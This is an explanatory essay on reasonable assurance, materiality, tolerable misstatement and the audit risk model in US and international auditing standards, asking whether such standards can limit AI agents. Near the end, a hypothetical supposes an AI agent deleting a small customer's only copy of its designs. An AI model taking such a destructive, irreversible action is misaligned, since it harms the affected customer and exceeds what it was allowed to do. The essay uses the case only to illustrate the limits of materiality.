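# Reasonable assurance, materiality and tolerable error: can financial control standards limit AI agents?

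## What does internal control promise, and why only reasonable assurance?

Internal control is the process by which an organisation's board, managers and staff try to meet its goals for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Most controls are ordinary, such as a manager's signature on an invoice, a lock on a storeroom or a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. US law has required listed companies to maintain accounting controls since 1977, and the outside auditors of the larger ones publish an opinion on whether those controls work. Congress and the auditing profession ask for *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that controls have prevented or detected every material failure. A failure is material if it is large or serious enough to matter to a reasonable person who relies on the accounts.

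Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions with little human review in between. Accountants developed the standard of reasonable assurance for clerks, managers and ledgers, where most mistakes are small and a later entry can correct them. An agent's failures may be rare but catastrophic or irreversible. It is hard to judge whether a standard that accepts some failure suits such a system, partly because people do not always mean the same thing by "reasonable assurance".

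### COSO's definition

The definition of internal control in general use comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsor COSO, which is named after a 1980s inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (1992). COSO revised it in 2013 and added guidance on generative AI in 2026.

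The 2013 edition of COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* defines internal control as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives. These objectives fall into three overlapping groups: operations (effectiveness, efficiency and the safeguarding of assets), reporting (reliable financial and other reports) and compliance (laws and regulations).

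COSO stresses that a process is a means, not an end, and that it consists of what people do at every level of the organisation, not merely of manuals and forms. A control always serves an objective that somebody has already chosen, and COSO treats choosing objectives as a precondition of internal control, not part of it. It warns that an organisation that sets its objectives badly may be unable to have effective internal control.

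### Controls in a payment process

Suppose a buyer at a manufacturer orders $48,000 of steel. The warehouse counts what arrives, the supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department pays it.

*Preventive* controls act before a payment is made. Software compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse count, and withholds payment if they don't match. A manager with authority over that amount approves the payment. The employee who adds new suppliers to the system cannot also release payments, so nobody acting alone can invent a supplier and pay it. Accountants call this last control "segregation of duties".

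Suppose the supplier sends the same invoice twice, once by post and once by email, with slightly different invoice numbers, and the company pays both. At the end of the month, an employee who does not handle payments compares the ledger with the supplier's statement and notices the extra $48,000. That comparison is a *detective* control. The next steps are *corrective* controls. The company takes the money back as a credit against its next order, fixes the ledger, and changes the software to flag invoices with the same supplier, date and amount even when their numbers differ.

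How much error the company can tolerate early in the process depends on what happens later. It can accept software that misses a few duplicates because someone will check again within thirty days and the supplier will still be there when they do.

Controls like these are only one of five components in COSO's framework. The others are the control environment (the integrity and competence of the people, and the example senior managers set), risk assessment, information and communication, and monitoring (checking whether the system still works).

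### Who builds the controls and who judges them

Management builds and runs the controls. Under COSO, the chief executive ultimately owns the system and the board of directors oversees it. Internal auditors evaluate the system but are not primarily responsible for establishing or maintaining it. External auditors may contribute useful information, but COSO does not count them as part of the system.

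The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, divides responsibility the same way in its general auditing standard, *AS 1000* (2024). Under paragraph .13, management establishes and maintains effective control over financial reporting and assesses how well it works, and the auditor expresses an opinion on its effectiveness. When the PCAOB consulted on the standard, one commenter observed that some investors may believe the auditor drafts the financial statements, and the board added words to make clear that preparing them is management's job. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, published this exchange and the PCAOB's reasons in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024).

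COSO and the PCAOB therefore use "reasonable assurance" differently. COSO uses it to describe what a system of controls gives the managers and directors who depend on it. The PCAOB uses it to describe how sure an auditor has become after gathering evidence. In a notice published by the SEC, the PCAOB calls this the auditor's "degree of satisfaction" that the evidence supports the financial statements.

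The steel buyer's controls might be excellent even if its auditor has tested too few payments to know it. The auditor might also work carefully and still wrongly conclude that there is no material weakness, which is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or caught.

### Why assurance cannot be absolute

COSO's first reason is that people make bad decisions and mistakes. Managers have to decide with the time and information they have, under business pressure, and some of their decisions will prove bad in hindsight. COSO's 1992 examples of mistakes include a supervisor who forgets to investigate exceptions or doesn't investigate them far enough; temporary staff who perform a control incorrectly while covering for a sick colleague; and a company that changes its computer system before anyone has learned to recognise signs of a malfunction.

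Management override occurs when a manager with enough authority overrules a procedure for an illegitimate purpose, such as inflating revenue before a share sale or reaching the earnings figure needed for a bonus. COSO distinguishes this from management *intervention*, where a manager departs from a procedure for a good reason because no system can anticipate every case. Managers usually intervene openly and leave a record, whereas they usually try to hide an override.

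Collusion defeats controls that depend on two people checking each other. If two independent reviewers each miss one error in twenty, both will miss about one error in four hundred. That calculation no longer holds if they have agreed to let a payment through. An employee who performs an important control can also defeat it by conspiring with a customer or supplier. COSO expects an organisation to design its controls against error, override and collusion, but concedes that even an effective system can fail against any of them.

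Internal control can offer less assurance when outside events affect whether an organisation meets its objective. COSO gives the example of an airline that wants 90% of its flights to depart on time. Its managers cannot control hurricanes and snowstorms, so internal control can offer at most reasonable assurance that they and the board learn in good time how far the airline is from its target. Servicing equipment every 500 hours is largely within the airline's control, so COSO allows that controls may give reasonable assurance of meeting that objective. This is a change from 1992, when COSO held that control could not give even reasonable assurance that operating objectives would be met, only that management would be aware of progress towards them. The 2013 edition allows for reasonable assurance of meeting operating objectives if outside events are unlikely to interfere or the organisation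 can predict them and reduce their effects.

The 2013 list adds another cause, which is that the objectives themselves may be unsuitable. COSO concludes that these limitations together rule out absolute assurance.

COSO calls the belief that internal control guarantees success "misguided", but it also says that reasonable assurance does not imply frequent failure. It reasons that several controls often address the same risk and that most people's daily work already serves the organisation's objectives. In its 1992 text, COSO expected well-controlled organisations to produce reliable financial statements year after year. That expectation is plausible, but COSO attached no failure rate to it.

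### From a bribery law to an auditing standard

The legal standard is older than COSO and was a response to bribery. Between 1974 and 1976, about 435 corporations told the SEC that they had made improper or questionable payments to foreign officials or political parties, according to Brennan (1990), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Amendments of 1988*. Congress then passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned such bribes and imposed accounting duties on every company with registered securities, including those that did no business abroad. The reasoning behind these duties was that a company that has to authorise and record its spending will find it harder to keep a secret fund for bribes.

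The duties now stand in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A company must keep records in "reasonable detail" and maintain internal accounting controls sufficient to give "reasonable assurances" on four points:

- employees carry out transactions as management has authorised;
- they record them well enough to prepare financial statements and to account for assets;
- nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation;
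- at reasonable intervals the company compares its records with the assets it actually has, and takes appropriate action on any differences.

The payment process fits this list closely. Authorisation prevents problems, comparison detects them, and "appropriate action" corrects them. The Senate's bill had called for "adequate" systems, but the conference report (U.S. Congress, 1977) records that the conferees struck the word as superfluous because the statute already set out what the controls had to achieve. They kept "reasonable assurances" without defining it.

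Companies soon complained that the standard was vague and expensive. The General Accounting Office investigated for Congress and reported that many companies believed compliance cost more than it was worth (GAO 1981). Brennan relates that over half of the companies that responded to its survey took this view. Yet about 77% answered "little or no extent" or "some extent" when asked how far compliance had raised their overall accounting costs. The respondents were subject to the law and had reason to want it relaxed, so their answers are better evidence that the law irritated them than of what it cost them. The SEC responded in 1981 with a policy statement from its chairman, who described the goal as letting a business that acts in good faith comply in an "innovative and cost-effective way".

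In 1988 Congress defined "reasonable assurances" and "reasonable detail" as the degree of assurance and level of detail that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The Senate's version, printed in the conference report, would also have required those officials to have in mind a comparison between a control's benefits and its costs, but the enacted text omits those words. Brennan notes that the conferees still considered the cost of compliance one relevant factor among several, and that they worried a cost-benefit standard might weaken companies' existing controls. The same amendments limited criminal liability to people who knowingly circumvent or fail to implement a system of controls, or who knowingly falsify records.

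Brennan thought the new definition made matters worse. He asked how prudent an official has to be, and whether "prudent" is stricter than "reasonable", given that courts use a similar test for trustees, who handle other people's money. He also objected that Congress had left out any materiality standard. His questions are fair. The definition explains "reasonable" by what a prudent official would do, but courts, regulators and companies still have to work out what that is.

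COSO adopted the phrase "reasonable assurance" in 1992 and kept it in 2013. Between those dates, the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were followed by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the Act, codified at *15 USC 7262*, requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and to assess whether that control was effective at year end. The section also gives the company's auditor a role in evaluating control. Sarbanes-Oxley kept the existing level of assurance. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* traced "reasonable assurance" in the implementing rules to the 1977 Act's "prudent officials" standard and described it as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

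The SEC returned to the subject in 2007 with its *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, which gave managers a way to evaluate controls from the top down, starting with the largest risks. Posner (2007) points out in a law firm's summary, *SEC's Guidance to Management on Evaluating Internal Control*, that the commission demanded no "absolute standard of exactitude" and left room for more than one acceptable answer. Two companies can therefore make different choices about the same risk and both be reasonable.

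Paragraph .14 of AS 1000, the latest restatement for auditors, describes reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance." The auditor reaches it by using due professional care and sufficient evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving a clean opinion on materially wrong accounts, to an "appropriately low level."

AS 1000 replaced four older standards, one of which contained a long passage on the limits of an audit: the auditor "is not an insurer", the report is not a guarantee, and the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself prove that the auditor did poor work. The PCAOB proposed to drop the passage, and many audit firms asked it to reconsider. One commenter feared that readers would infer a new level of assurance between reasonable and absolute. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, argued in its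 *Comment Letter* (2023) that parts of the proposal would confuse investors about how much assurance an audit gives. The worry about confusion was real, although firms also had their own interest in the passage, since a statement that auditors are not insurers is useful in court.

The PCAOB left the passage out but added the words "not absolute assurance". It insisted in the notice published by the SEC that the meaning had not changed. Unlike COSO's, its reasons why an auditor cannot be certain concern evidence. Auditors test only a selection of items, accounting estimates are inherently uncertain, and people who commit fraud falsify documents. Auditors must often rely on evidence that is "persuasive rather than convincing".

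### The cost argument

Human failings make perfect control impossible, but companies also stop well short of the best control they could achieve, usually because of the cost. In 1992, COSO listed cost among the limitations of internal control and advised managers to weigh the risk of failure and its likely effect against the cost of a new control. Its 2013 list of limitations omits cost.

In an invented example, the steel buyer pays 100,000 invoices a year, one in a hundred is wrong, and the average overpayment is $500. With no controls, it would lose 1,000 × $500, or $500,000 a year. Matching invoices to orders stops 90% of the errors. A monthly reconciliation finds and recovers 80% of the remaining overpayments. A second reviewer with a salary of $60,000 would halve what is left.

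| Controls in place | Yearly cost of controls | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Matching | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Matching and reconciliation | $95,000 | $10,000 | $105,000 |
| Matching, reconciliation and second reviewer | $155,000 | $5,000 | $160,000 |

The company should stop after the reconciliation, because the reviewer costs $60,000 and saves $5,000. More generally, if *c* is spending on controls and *L(c)* is the expected loss that remains, the company should minimize *c* + *L(c)*. If spending can vary smoothly, the minimum is where one more dollar spent on controls reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −*L′(c)* = 1. Spending beyond that point still prevents errors, but it costs more than it saves.

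In the table, the *inherent risk*, which is the risk before any control acts, is $500,000 a year, and the *residual risk*, which remains after the controls have acted, is $10,000. *Risk tolerance* is the amount of residual risk the organisation has decided to accept for a given objective, and it cannot be calculated by arithmetic alone. If the directors will accept $25,000 a year in lost payments, the two controls are enough. If they will accept only $8,000, they must hire the reviewer at a loss or redesign the process. COSO's airline made this kind of decision when it aimed for 90% punctuality and accepted that one flight in ten may leave late.

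In practice, COSO observes, companies can often estimate a control's cost fairly precisely but have to guess at its benefit, which depends on how likely the unwanted event is and how much harm it would do. Several controls may address the same risk, so the value of each depends on the others. A control's value also depends on the type of business. Detailed records of how often customers order are vital to a mail-order company but of little use to a builder of custom yachts. COSO also counts the harm that excessive control does to the business, such as the loans a bank loses when it makes creditworthy borrowers "jump through hoops".

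The same trade-off appears in auditing. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, describe some risk of material misstatement as acceptable for reasons of economic efficiency. They asked 17 members of company audit committees, who supervise auditors, to each compare 12 pairs of audit teams, to find out how much the members value accuracy.

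The cost-benefit argument is most convincing when the party that saves money on controls also bears the loss. A prudent official looking after "their own affairs" counts the losses that fall on the company. But a bribe that wins a contract may benefit the company and harm somebody else, so a firm that weighed only its own costs and benefits would spend too little on preventing bribery. The conferees' unease about a cost-benefit test in the bribery law makes sense for this reason. So does the GAO's opposition to a materiality threshold, which Brennan reports was based on the Act's purpose of preventing bribery rather than informing investors.

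### Limited assurance

Accountants also offer a lower level of assurance, called *limited assurance*. The practitioner gathers less evidence, often mainly by asking questions and analysing trends, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance supports a positive statement, for example that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects.

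The negative form is weaker than it sounds, because a person who has hardly looked can truthfully say that nothing came to their attention. The SEC does not let managers use it when they report on their own controls. O'Reilly's *Annual and Quarterly Reporting Requirements* explains that management must state directly whether internal control is functioning effectively, and cannot call it effective if a material weakness exists at year end.

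Researchers have tested whether readers notice the difference between the two grades. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave participants either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, and varied whether the report included sentences contrasting the two levels in evidence and assurance provided. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, studied the question in sustainability reporting, examining how a company's choice of assurance level affects the confidence of experienced auditors and of MBA students standing in for investors.

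### A high level, but no number

Neither the 1977 Act, nor COSO's definition, nor AS 1000 attaches a percentage to reasonable assurance. The international auditing standard ISA 200, which the PCAOB quotes in the notice that the SEC published, is no more exact. It describes assurance as "high, but not absolute" and requires audit risk to be "acceptably low". During the consultation on AS 1000, one commenter asked for guidance on determining whether audit risk is low enough. The PCAOB replied that this was outside the standard's scope.

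Phrases of this kind can be given numbers. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* asked state and federal trial judges across the United States to place six legal standards, including "beyond a reasonable doubt", on a scale from 0 to 100%. In accounting, *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions* used a questionnaire to find the lowest probability that auditors in Hong Kong and other places would attach to various verbal expressions. Its review of earlier work found signs that numbers communicate probability better than words, but little agreement on whether a single figure or a range works best. A judge's percentage for criminal guilt cannot be applied directly to an audit opinion, because the evidence and the consequences of a mistake differ.

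Because paragraph .14 gives no number for "high", an auditor could take it to mean 95% and accept a one-in-twenty chance of missing a material failure, or take it to mean 99.9% and accept a chance of one in a thousand. The missing number matters more for a company trying to prevent something it has never observed than for one that can count its payment errors each month and see what they cost.

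## How large must an error be before controls have to catch it?

Auditors put a figure, called *materiality*, on the errors that controls must catch, although nobody has attached a percentage to reasonable assurance. For a company that earns $100 million before tax, materiality is often about $5 million. Auditors use it to decide which accounts to examine, how many items to test and which weaknesses in a company's controls to report. The $5 million comes from professional custom, while the law supplies only the general test of what a reasonable investor would consider important.

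### The reasonable investor

The legal test comes from a takeover dispute. TSC Industries asked its shareholders to vote on its acquisition by National Industries, and sent them a document that reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document omitted unfavourable information contained in a later letter from the same bank, as well as large purchases of National's shares, by National and a mutual fund, that suggested manipulation.

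In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important when deciding how to vote. The appeals court had ruled for Northway under a broader test, which treated as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might consider important". Almost any fact might matter to somebody, so that test left very little that a company could safely omit.

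Auditors of US listed companies apply the same test under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which quotes another passage of the judgment to say that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as having significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Auditors in Europe and many other countries follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 320* (2010) treats an error as material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users make based on the accounts.

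CEAOB (2022), a survey by the committee of European audit regulators, explains that auditors consider the needs that users of the accounts share as a group, and disregard the effect of an error on particular individuals whose needs may differ. Auditors also assume that users know something about business and accounting, read the accounts with reasonable diligence and understand that an audit does not look for every error.

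### A company that earns $100 million

An auditor can't work out from a test about reasonable investors how many invoices to check, so the PCAOB requires the auditor to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as a specified amount. An auditor might proceed as follows.

| Figure | How the auditor reaches it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | From the company's accounts | $100,000,000 |
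| Overall materiality | 5% of pre-tax income | $5,000,000 |
| Tolerable misstatement | 75% of overall materiality | $3,750,000 |
| "Clearly trivial" line | 5% of overall materiality | $250,000 |

*Overall materiality* applies to the accounts as a whole. *Tolerable misstatement* is the largest error the auditor will accept in a single account or class of transactions. International standards call the planning figure below overall materiality "performance materiality", and use "tolerable misstatement" when an auditor applies that figure to a particular sample. The two amounts are often the same. Errors below the *clearly trivial* line are too small for the auditor to list.

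Suppose the auditor finds that the company has overvalued its stock by $3.5 million, and managers refuse to correct it. If this is the only error, and nothing about its nature makes it worse, the auditor can give a clean opinion because the error is below the $5 million materiality threshold. If the auditor had set materiality at 3% of income, or $3 million, the same error would have led to a qualified opinion, which declares the accounts fair except for that item. CEAOB uses a similar case to show that the auditor's choice of threshold can decide which opinion the company receives.

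These figures can change during the audit. If income is $60 million instead of the $100 million that managers forecast, 5% of it is $3 million and tolerable misstatement falls to $2.25 million. The auditor then has to consider whether the work planned around the larger figures was enough. Some accounts also need a lower threshold from the start. AS 2105 gives the example of transactions with related parties, such as a director's family business, where a conflict of interest may make investors care about a much smaller sum.

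### Adding small errors together

Tolerable misstatement is lower than materiality because errors add up. If the company overstates its inventory by $3 million and its sales by $2.5 million, neither error is material alone, but together they overstate income by $5.5 million. An auditor who accepted an error of up to $5 million in each of ten accounts could in principle approve financial statements that were wrong by $50 million.

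The $1.25 million gap between tolerable misstatement and materiality allows for errors that nobody finds, but it does not guarantee that their total stays below materiality. Two accounts that each contained an undetected error of $3 million would together exceed materiality, even though each was within the limit. The auditor relies on several accounts being unlikely to be close to the limit and wrong in the same direction at once. The PCAOB asks for this probability to be "appropriately low", again without giving a number.

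Honest mistakes partly cancel out, as when one clerk records an expense twice and another forgets to record one. But a manager who wants to report a higher profit will push every estimate in the direction that raises it. Twenty errors of $250,000 add up to $5 million if they all increase income. Auditors therefore keep a running total of the errors above the "clearly trivial" threshold and ask managers to correct them, including errors that would not affect the audit opinion on their own.

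The same reasoning applies to a group of companies. If the $100 million company has eight subsidiaries, the auditor cannot allow each a $5 million error. AS 2105 requires a smaller figure for each subsidiary, so that their combined errors are unlikely to be material.

### Which percentages are custom

AS 2105 contains no percentages. It requires tolerable misstatement to be less than materiality but leaves the auditor to decide how much less. ISA 320 gives two examples, 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, but allows higher or lower figures. The 5%, 75% and 5% in the worked example are therefore conventions of the accounting firms.

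In its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, compared eight audit firms' internal guidance on materiality. For listed companies and other public interest entities, three firms capped materiality at 5% of pre-tax profit and four allowed up to 10%. When the FRC applied the firms' ranges to an invented company with a profit of £100 million, materiality could be £3 million at one firm and £10 million at another. Most of the firms set performance materiality between 40% and 80% of overall materiality, and all eight set the threshold for clearly trivial errors at no more than 5% of overall materiality.

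In *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, Eilifsen and Messier (2015) reported that eight of the largest US firms were highly consistent in their benchmarks and percentages. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British findings, because firms can agree that profit is the usual benchmark and 5% is an ordinary figure, and still permit ranges wide enough for one auditor to accept twice as much error as another.

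American audit firms do not normally publish the figures they choose within those ranges, so their practice is harder to observe. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses the actual amounts for 2,150 US companies, taken from documents that the eight largest audit firms gave PCAOB inspectors between 2005 and 2015. The most common figure was 5% of pre-tax income, but many audits departed from it. Income, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar amounts, so auditors were not simply multiplying profit by 5%.

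They also found that auditors who chose figures near the top of the normal range worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, their clients later had to restate their accounts more often. PCAOB inspectors chose many of these audits because they looked risky, so the sample may not represent all audits. The correlation also does not prove that loose thresholds caused the restatements, but it is what one would expect if auditors look less closely when the threshold is higher.

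The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the percentage. CEAOB found that auditors of banks and insurers most often used total equity, but some used profit, revenue or total assets. It calculated materiality for an illustrative insurer using percentages typical of the 495 European audits it had surveyed:

| Benchmark | Amount (€ million) | Percentage | Materiality (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
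| Pre-tax profit | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Revenue | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| Equity | 18,000 | 1.75% | 315 |
| Total assets | 300,000 | 0.75% | 2,250 |

If the auditor bases materiality on total assets, the threshold is larger than the insurer's profit for the year. The regulators advised auditors to reconsider that benchmark for banks and insurers.

Auditors can have good reasons to use a benchmark other than profit. A company with $2 billion of revenue that happens to make only $2 million of profit would have a materiality of $100,000 under the 5% convention, and its auditor would have to look for errors too small to matter to investors. The auditor may use revenue or an average of several years' profits instead. But an auditor who wants to do less work can use the same discretion to pick a benchmark that gives a higher materiality. In an earlier review, the FRC found that in most cases auditors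 had set materiality at the maximum their firm allowed.

### How the figure shapes controls

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, requires the auditor to use the same materiality for a company's controls as for its accounts. Managers know the auditor will judge their controls by this figure, so it affects which controls they build and how carefully they run them.

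Materiality first affects *scope*, meaning the accounts whose controls the auditor will test. An account is significant if there is a reasonable possibility that it contains an error that would be material, alone or combined with other errors. The auditor judges this as if there were no controls. In the example, $40 million of stock is in scope. A $1 million balance of prepaid rent probably is not, because the company cannot overstate it by more than $1 million. A $1 million liability may be in scope, because a company that forgot to record its debts might owe $20 million. Auditors may also leave out a small subsidiary if it and the others they have left out could not together contribute to a material error.

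Companies choose their own *approval limits*, and a sensible limit depends on how many payments fall below it and on what other controls would catch. They cannot set it at $3.75 million, because smaller errors add up. Suppose department managers may approve purchases of up to $50,000 by themselves, and they approve 20,000 a year at an average of $30,000. If 1% of these payments are entirely wrong, the company loses 200 × $30,000, or $6 million, which is more than materiality. If a monthly reconciliation catches 90% of the errors, the remaining $600,000 is tolerable. The company also has to watch for people who split a $90,000 order into two of $45,000 to avoid a second signature.

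A manager's review has to be precise enough to detect an error that matters. Suppose a company spends $80 million a year on wages, and its finance director investigates only differences of more than 5% from the forecast. She would ignore a $4 million error, so only a little more than $1 million of error elsewhere would make the accounts materially wrong. The review would be much more useful if she investigated differences above 2%, or $1.6 million. Reviewing wages every month at 5% does not solve the problem, because the monthly threshold is about $333,000, and an error of that size repeated for twelve months also comes to $4 million.

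The PCAOB applies this reasoning to *compensating controls*, which make up for the failure of another control. Under AS 2201, a compensating control mitigates that failure only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. A chief executive who glances at the quarterly results may notice a very large error, but that review is not precise enough to replace a missing reconciliation.

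The threshold also determines how much auditors test. In a simple method that CEAOB describes, an auditor who expects no errors divides tolerable misstatement by a confidence factor to get a sampling interval, then divides the total value of the account by that interval to get the number of items to test. The confidence factor is larger when the auditor wants to be more certain. For $200 million owed by customers, a confidence factor of 2 and tolerable misstatement of $3.75 million, the interval is $1.875 million and the auditor tests 107 items. If the auditor had set overall materiality at 10% of income instead of 5%, tolerable misstatement would be $7.5 million and 54 items would be enough.

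### Three grades of failure

When a control turns out to be faulty, the auditor has to decide how serious the fault is. AS 2201 has three grades:

- A *deficiency* exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow employees, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in time. The company may lack a control it needs, have one that would not work even if everyone followed it, or have a good one that somebody fails to perform.
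- A *significant deficiency* is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.
- A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

Suppose nobody at the $100 million company checks travel claims that total $200,000 a year. This is a deficiency, but even if every claim were false, the error would be below the clearly trivial threshold. If nobody counts the stock in a warehouse that holds $3 million of goods, an auditor might reasonably call that a significant deficiency. If sales staff can alter the terms of contracts worth $40 million and nobody reviews the changes, the company probably has a material weakness.

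A deficiency's grade depends on the errors it could let through, whether or not any have occurred. The contracts may all be correct this year, but the company still has a material weakness if it was relying on luck. Auditors also add up deficiencies, as they do errors, so several minor ones that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness.

Only a material weakness, the most serious grade of deficiency, changes the auditor's opinion, and a single one obliges the auditor to declare that the company's internal control is not effective. The auditor reports lesser deficiencies privately to managers, and significant ones to the audit committee as well, but does not have to search for them. A company can therefore receive a clean opinion on its controls while they have many small faults that nobody has looked for.

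### From "more than remote" to "reasonable possibility"

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, issued in 2004, defined a material weakness as one that created a "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement, wording the PCAOB has since changed. In one of the standard's examples, a company failed to reconcile accounts between its subsidiaries. The PCAOB classed this as a material weakness because the unexplained differences were material, such errors had happened often and no other control made up for the failure.

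In 2007 the PCAOB replaced the standard with what is now AS 2201 and changed "more than remote" to "reasonable possibility". The formal threshold changed very little. The PCAOB took the new phrase's meaning from an older accounting rule on uncertain losses, which divides future events into *probable*, *reasonably possible* and *remote*, and defines "reasonably possible" as more than remote but less than likely. A "reasonable possibility" includes both probable and reasonably possible events, so it still covers everything above remote.

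The PCAOB changed the wording because it believed companies and auditors had been reading the old version too strictly. If auditors think "more than remote" covers anything imaginable, they will test and report a great deal that hardly matters. With the new phrase, the PCAOB directed them towards plausible failures. It still does not require them to express the likelihood as a percentage or range.

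This definition can exclude rare failures, even very large ones. A fault must be both likely enough and large enough to count as a material weakness, and more of one does not make up for too little of the other. Suppose one faulty control creates a one-in-five chance of a $6 million misstatement, and another creates a one-in-200 chance of a $500 million misstatement. The expected misstatement is $1.2 million in the first case and $2.5 million in the second, but an auditor who considers one in 200 to be remote would report only the first as a material weakness.

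### Small errors that are material

By the late 1990s, some companies were treating 5% as permission to misstate their accounts by less than that. The SEC's staff responded in 1999 with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99). The staff accepted a percentage as a starting point but rejected relying on it alone, because an error below the threshold can still be material.

A small error can matter because of what it hides. Suppose analysts expect the $100 million company to earn $100.2 million, but it earns $99.9 million. If managers overstate income by $400,000, the company appears to beat the forecast. The error is less than a tenth of the materiality threshold, but investors might have sold their shares had they known about it. An error of $150,000 can also turn a loss of $100,000 into a profit of $50,000. SAB 99 also covers errors that mask a change in the trend of earnings, increase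 managers' pay or conceal an unlawful transaction. A $50,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee may be material even though the amount is trivial.

Intentionally recording immaterial errors to smooth earnings was one of the more widespread abuses that SAB 99 addressed, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1999). Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements* states that such errors may be illegal even if they are immaterial, and that auditors must report them to the audit committee. Brennan complained that the 1977 law on company records has no materiality threshold. However, the SEC staff did not ask companies to pursue every small mistake at any price. They wrote that "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds," as quoted in the Journal of Accountancy.

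SAB 99 is more useful for judging errors than for finding them. The PCAOB acknowledges in AS 2105 that it is ordinarily impractical to design audit procedures to detect errors that are material only because of their nature. An auditor who comes across the $50,000 bribe must take it seriously, but a test designed to find errors of $3.75 million will probably miss it. Controls have a similar problem if managers design them around the same amount. AS 2201 partly compensates for this by treating any fraud by senior managers, whatever its size, as an indicator of a material weakness.

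Companies also use qualitative factors to argue that numerically large errors are immaterial. Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said his staff often heard this argument. He warned that the wish to avoid a restatement, and the scrutiny or litigation that could follow, might bias a company, its auditor or its audit committee.

### Whose harm counts

In every version of the test, an error matters because of its effect on people who use the accounts. Other harm the company causes counts only if it also affects investors' decisions. Suppose a factory explosion kills ten people and the company correctly records the damage, the compensation and the likely fines. The accounts contain no misstatement, and an auditor could conclude that controls over financial reporting were effective.

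Harm to outsiders affects a company's accounts indirectly. A company that poisons a river may face lawsuits, and the PCAOB lists the possibility of significant liabilities among the reasons to examine an account closely. But only the sum the company may have to pay counts. That sum can be much less than the harm the company did, and may be zero if the victims cannot prove who was responsible.

Accountants developed materiality to judge financial statements, so this is not a defect in how they use it. The SEC (1999) cautioned that SAB 99 was not a definitive guide to materiality in other contexts, such as auditor independence. COSO's objectives go beyond reporting, so a company can set separate limits for injuries, leaks of personal data or pollution. Some AI laws similarly define serious harm in terms of deaths or property damage. The convention of 5% of profit does not help a company or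 lawmaker choose such limits.

It would give perverse answers. Suppose an AI agent at a software supplier deletes a small customer's only copy of its designs, and the customer loses $3 million and closes. If the supplier earns $10 million a year, the loss is six times its materiality of $500,000. If the supplier earns $10 billion, materiality is $500 million and the loss is far below the clearly trivial line, even though the harm to the customer is the same.

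## How often may a control fail and still be relied on?

Auditors limit how often a control may fail, as well as how large an error it may let through. They call the first limit the *tolerable deviation rate*, and it can be as high as 5% or 10%. An auditor can rely on a control that fails one time in twenty because other controls and the auditor's own tests may also catch a mistake before the accounts are published.

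### The audit risk model

Auditors describe how these safeguards combine with a short formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that an account would contain a material error if the company had no controls. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's controls miss such an error, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. In standards that the SEC published in 2010, the PCAOB explains that inherent and control risk belong to the company, so the auditor can assess them but not change them. The auditor can change detection risk by testing more or less.

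Take the company from the earlier example, which earns $100 million and whose customers owe it $200 million. Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% audit risk on that balance and assumes an inherent risk of 100%. If the controls would catch a material error about half the time, control risk is 50% and the auditor can accept a detection risk of 5% ÷ 50%, or 10%. With tolerable misstatement of $3.75 million and no errors expected, the auditor's assessment of the controls has a large effect on the amount of testing:

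| Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Customer balances to test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 160 |
| 50% | 10% | 123 |
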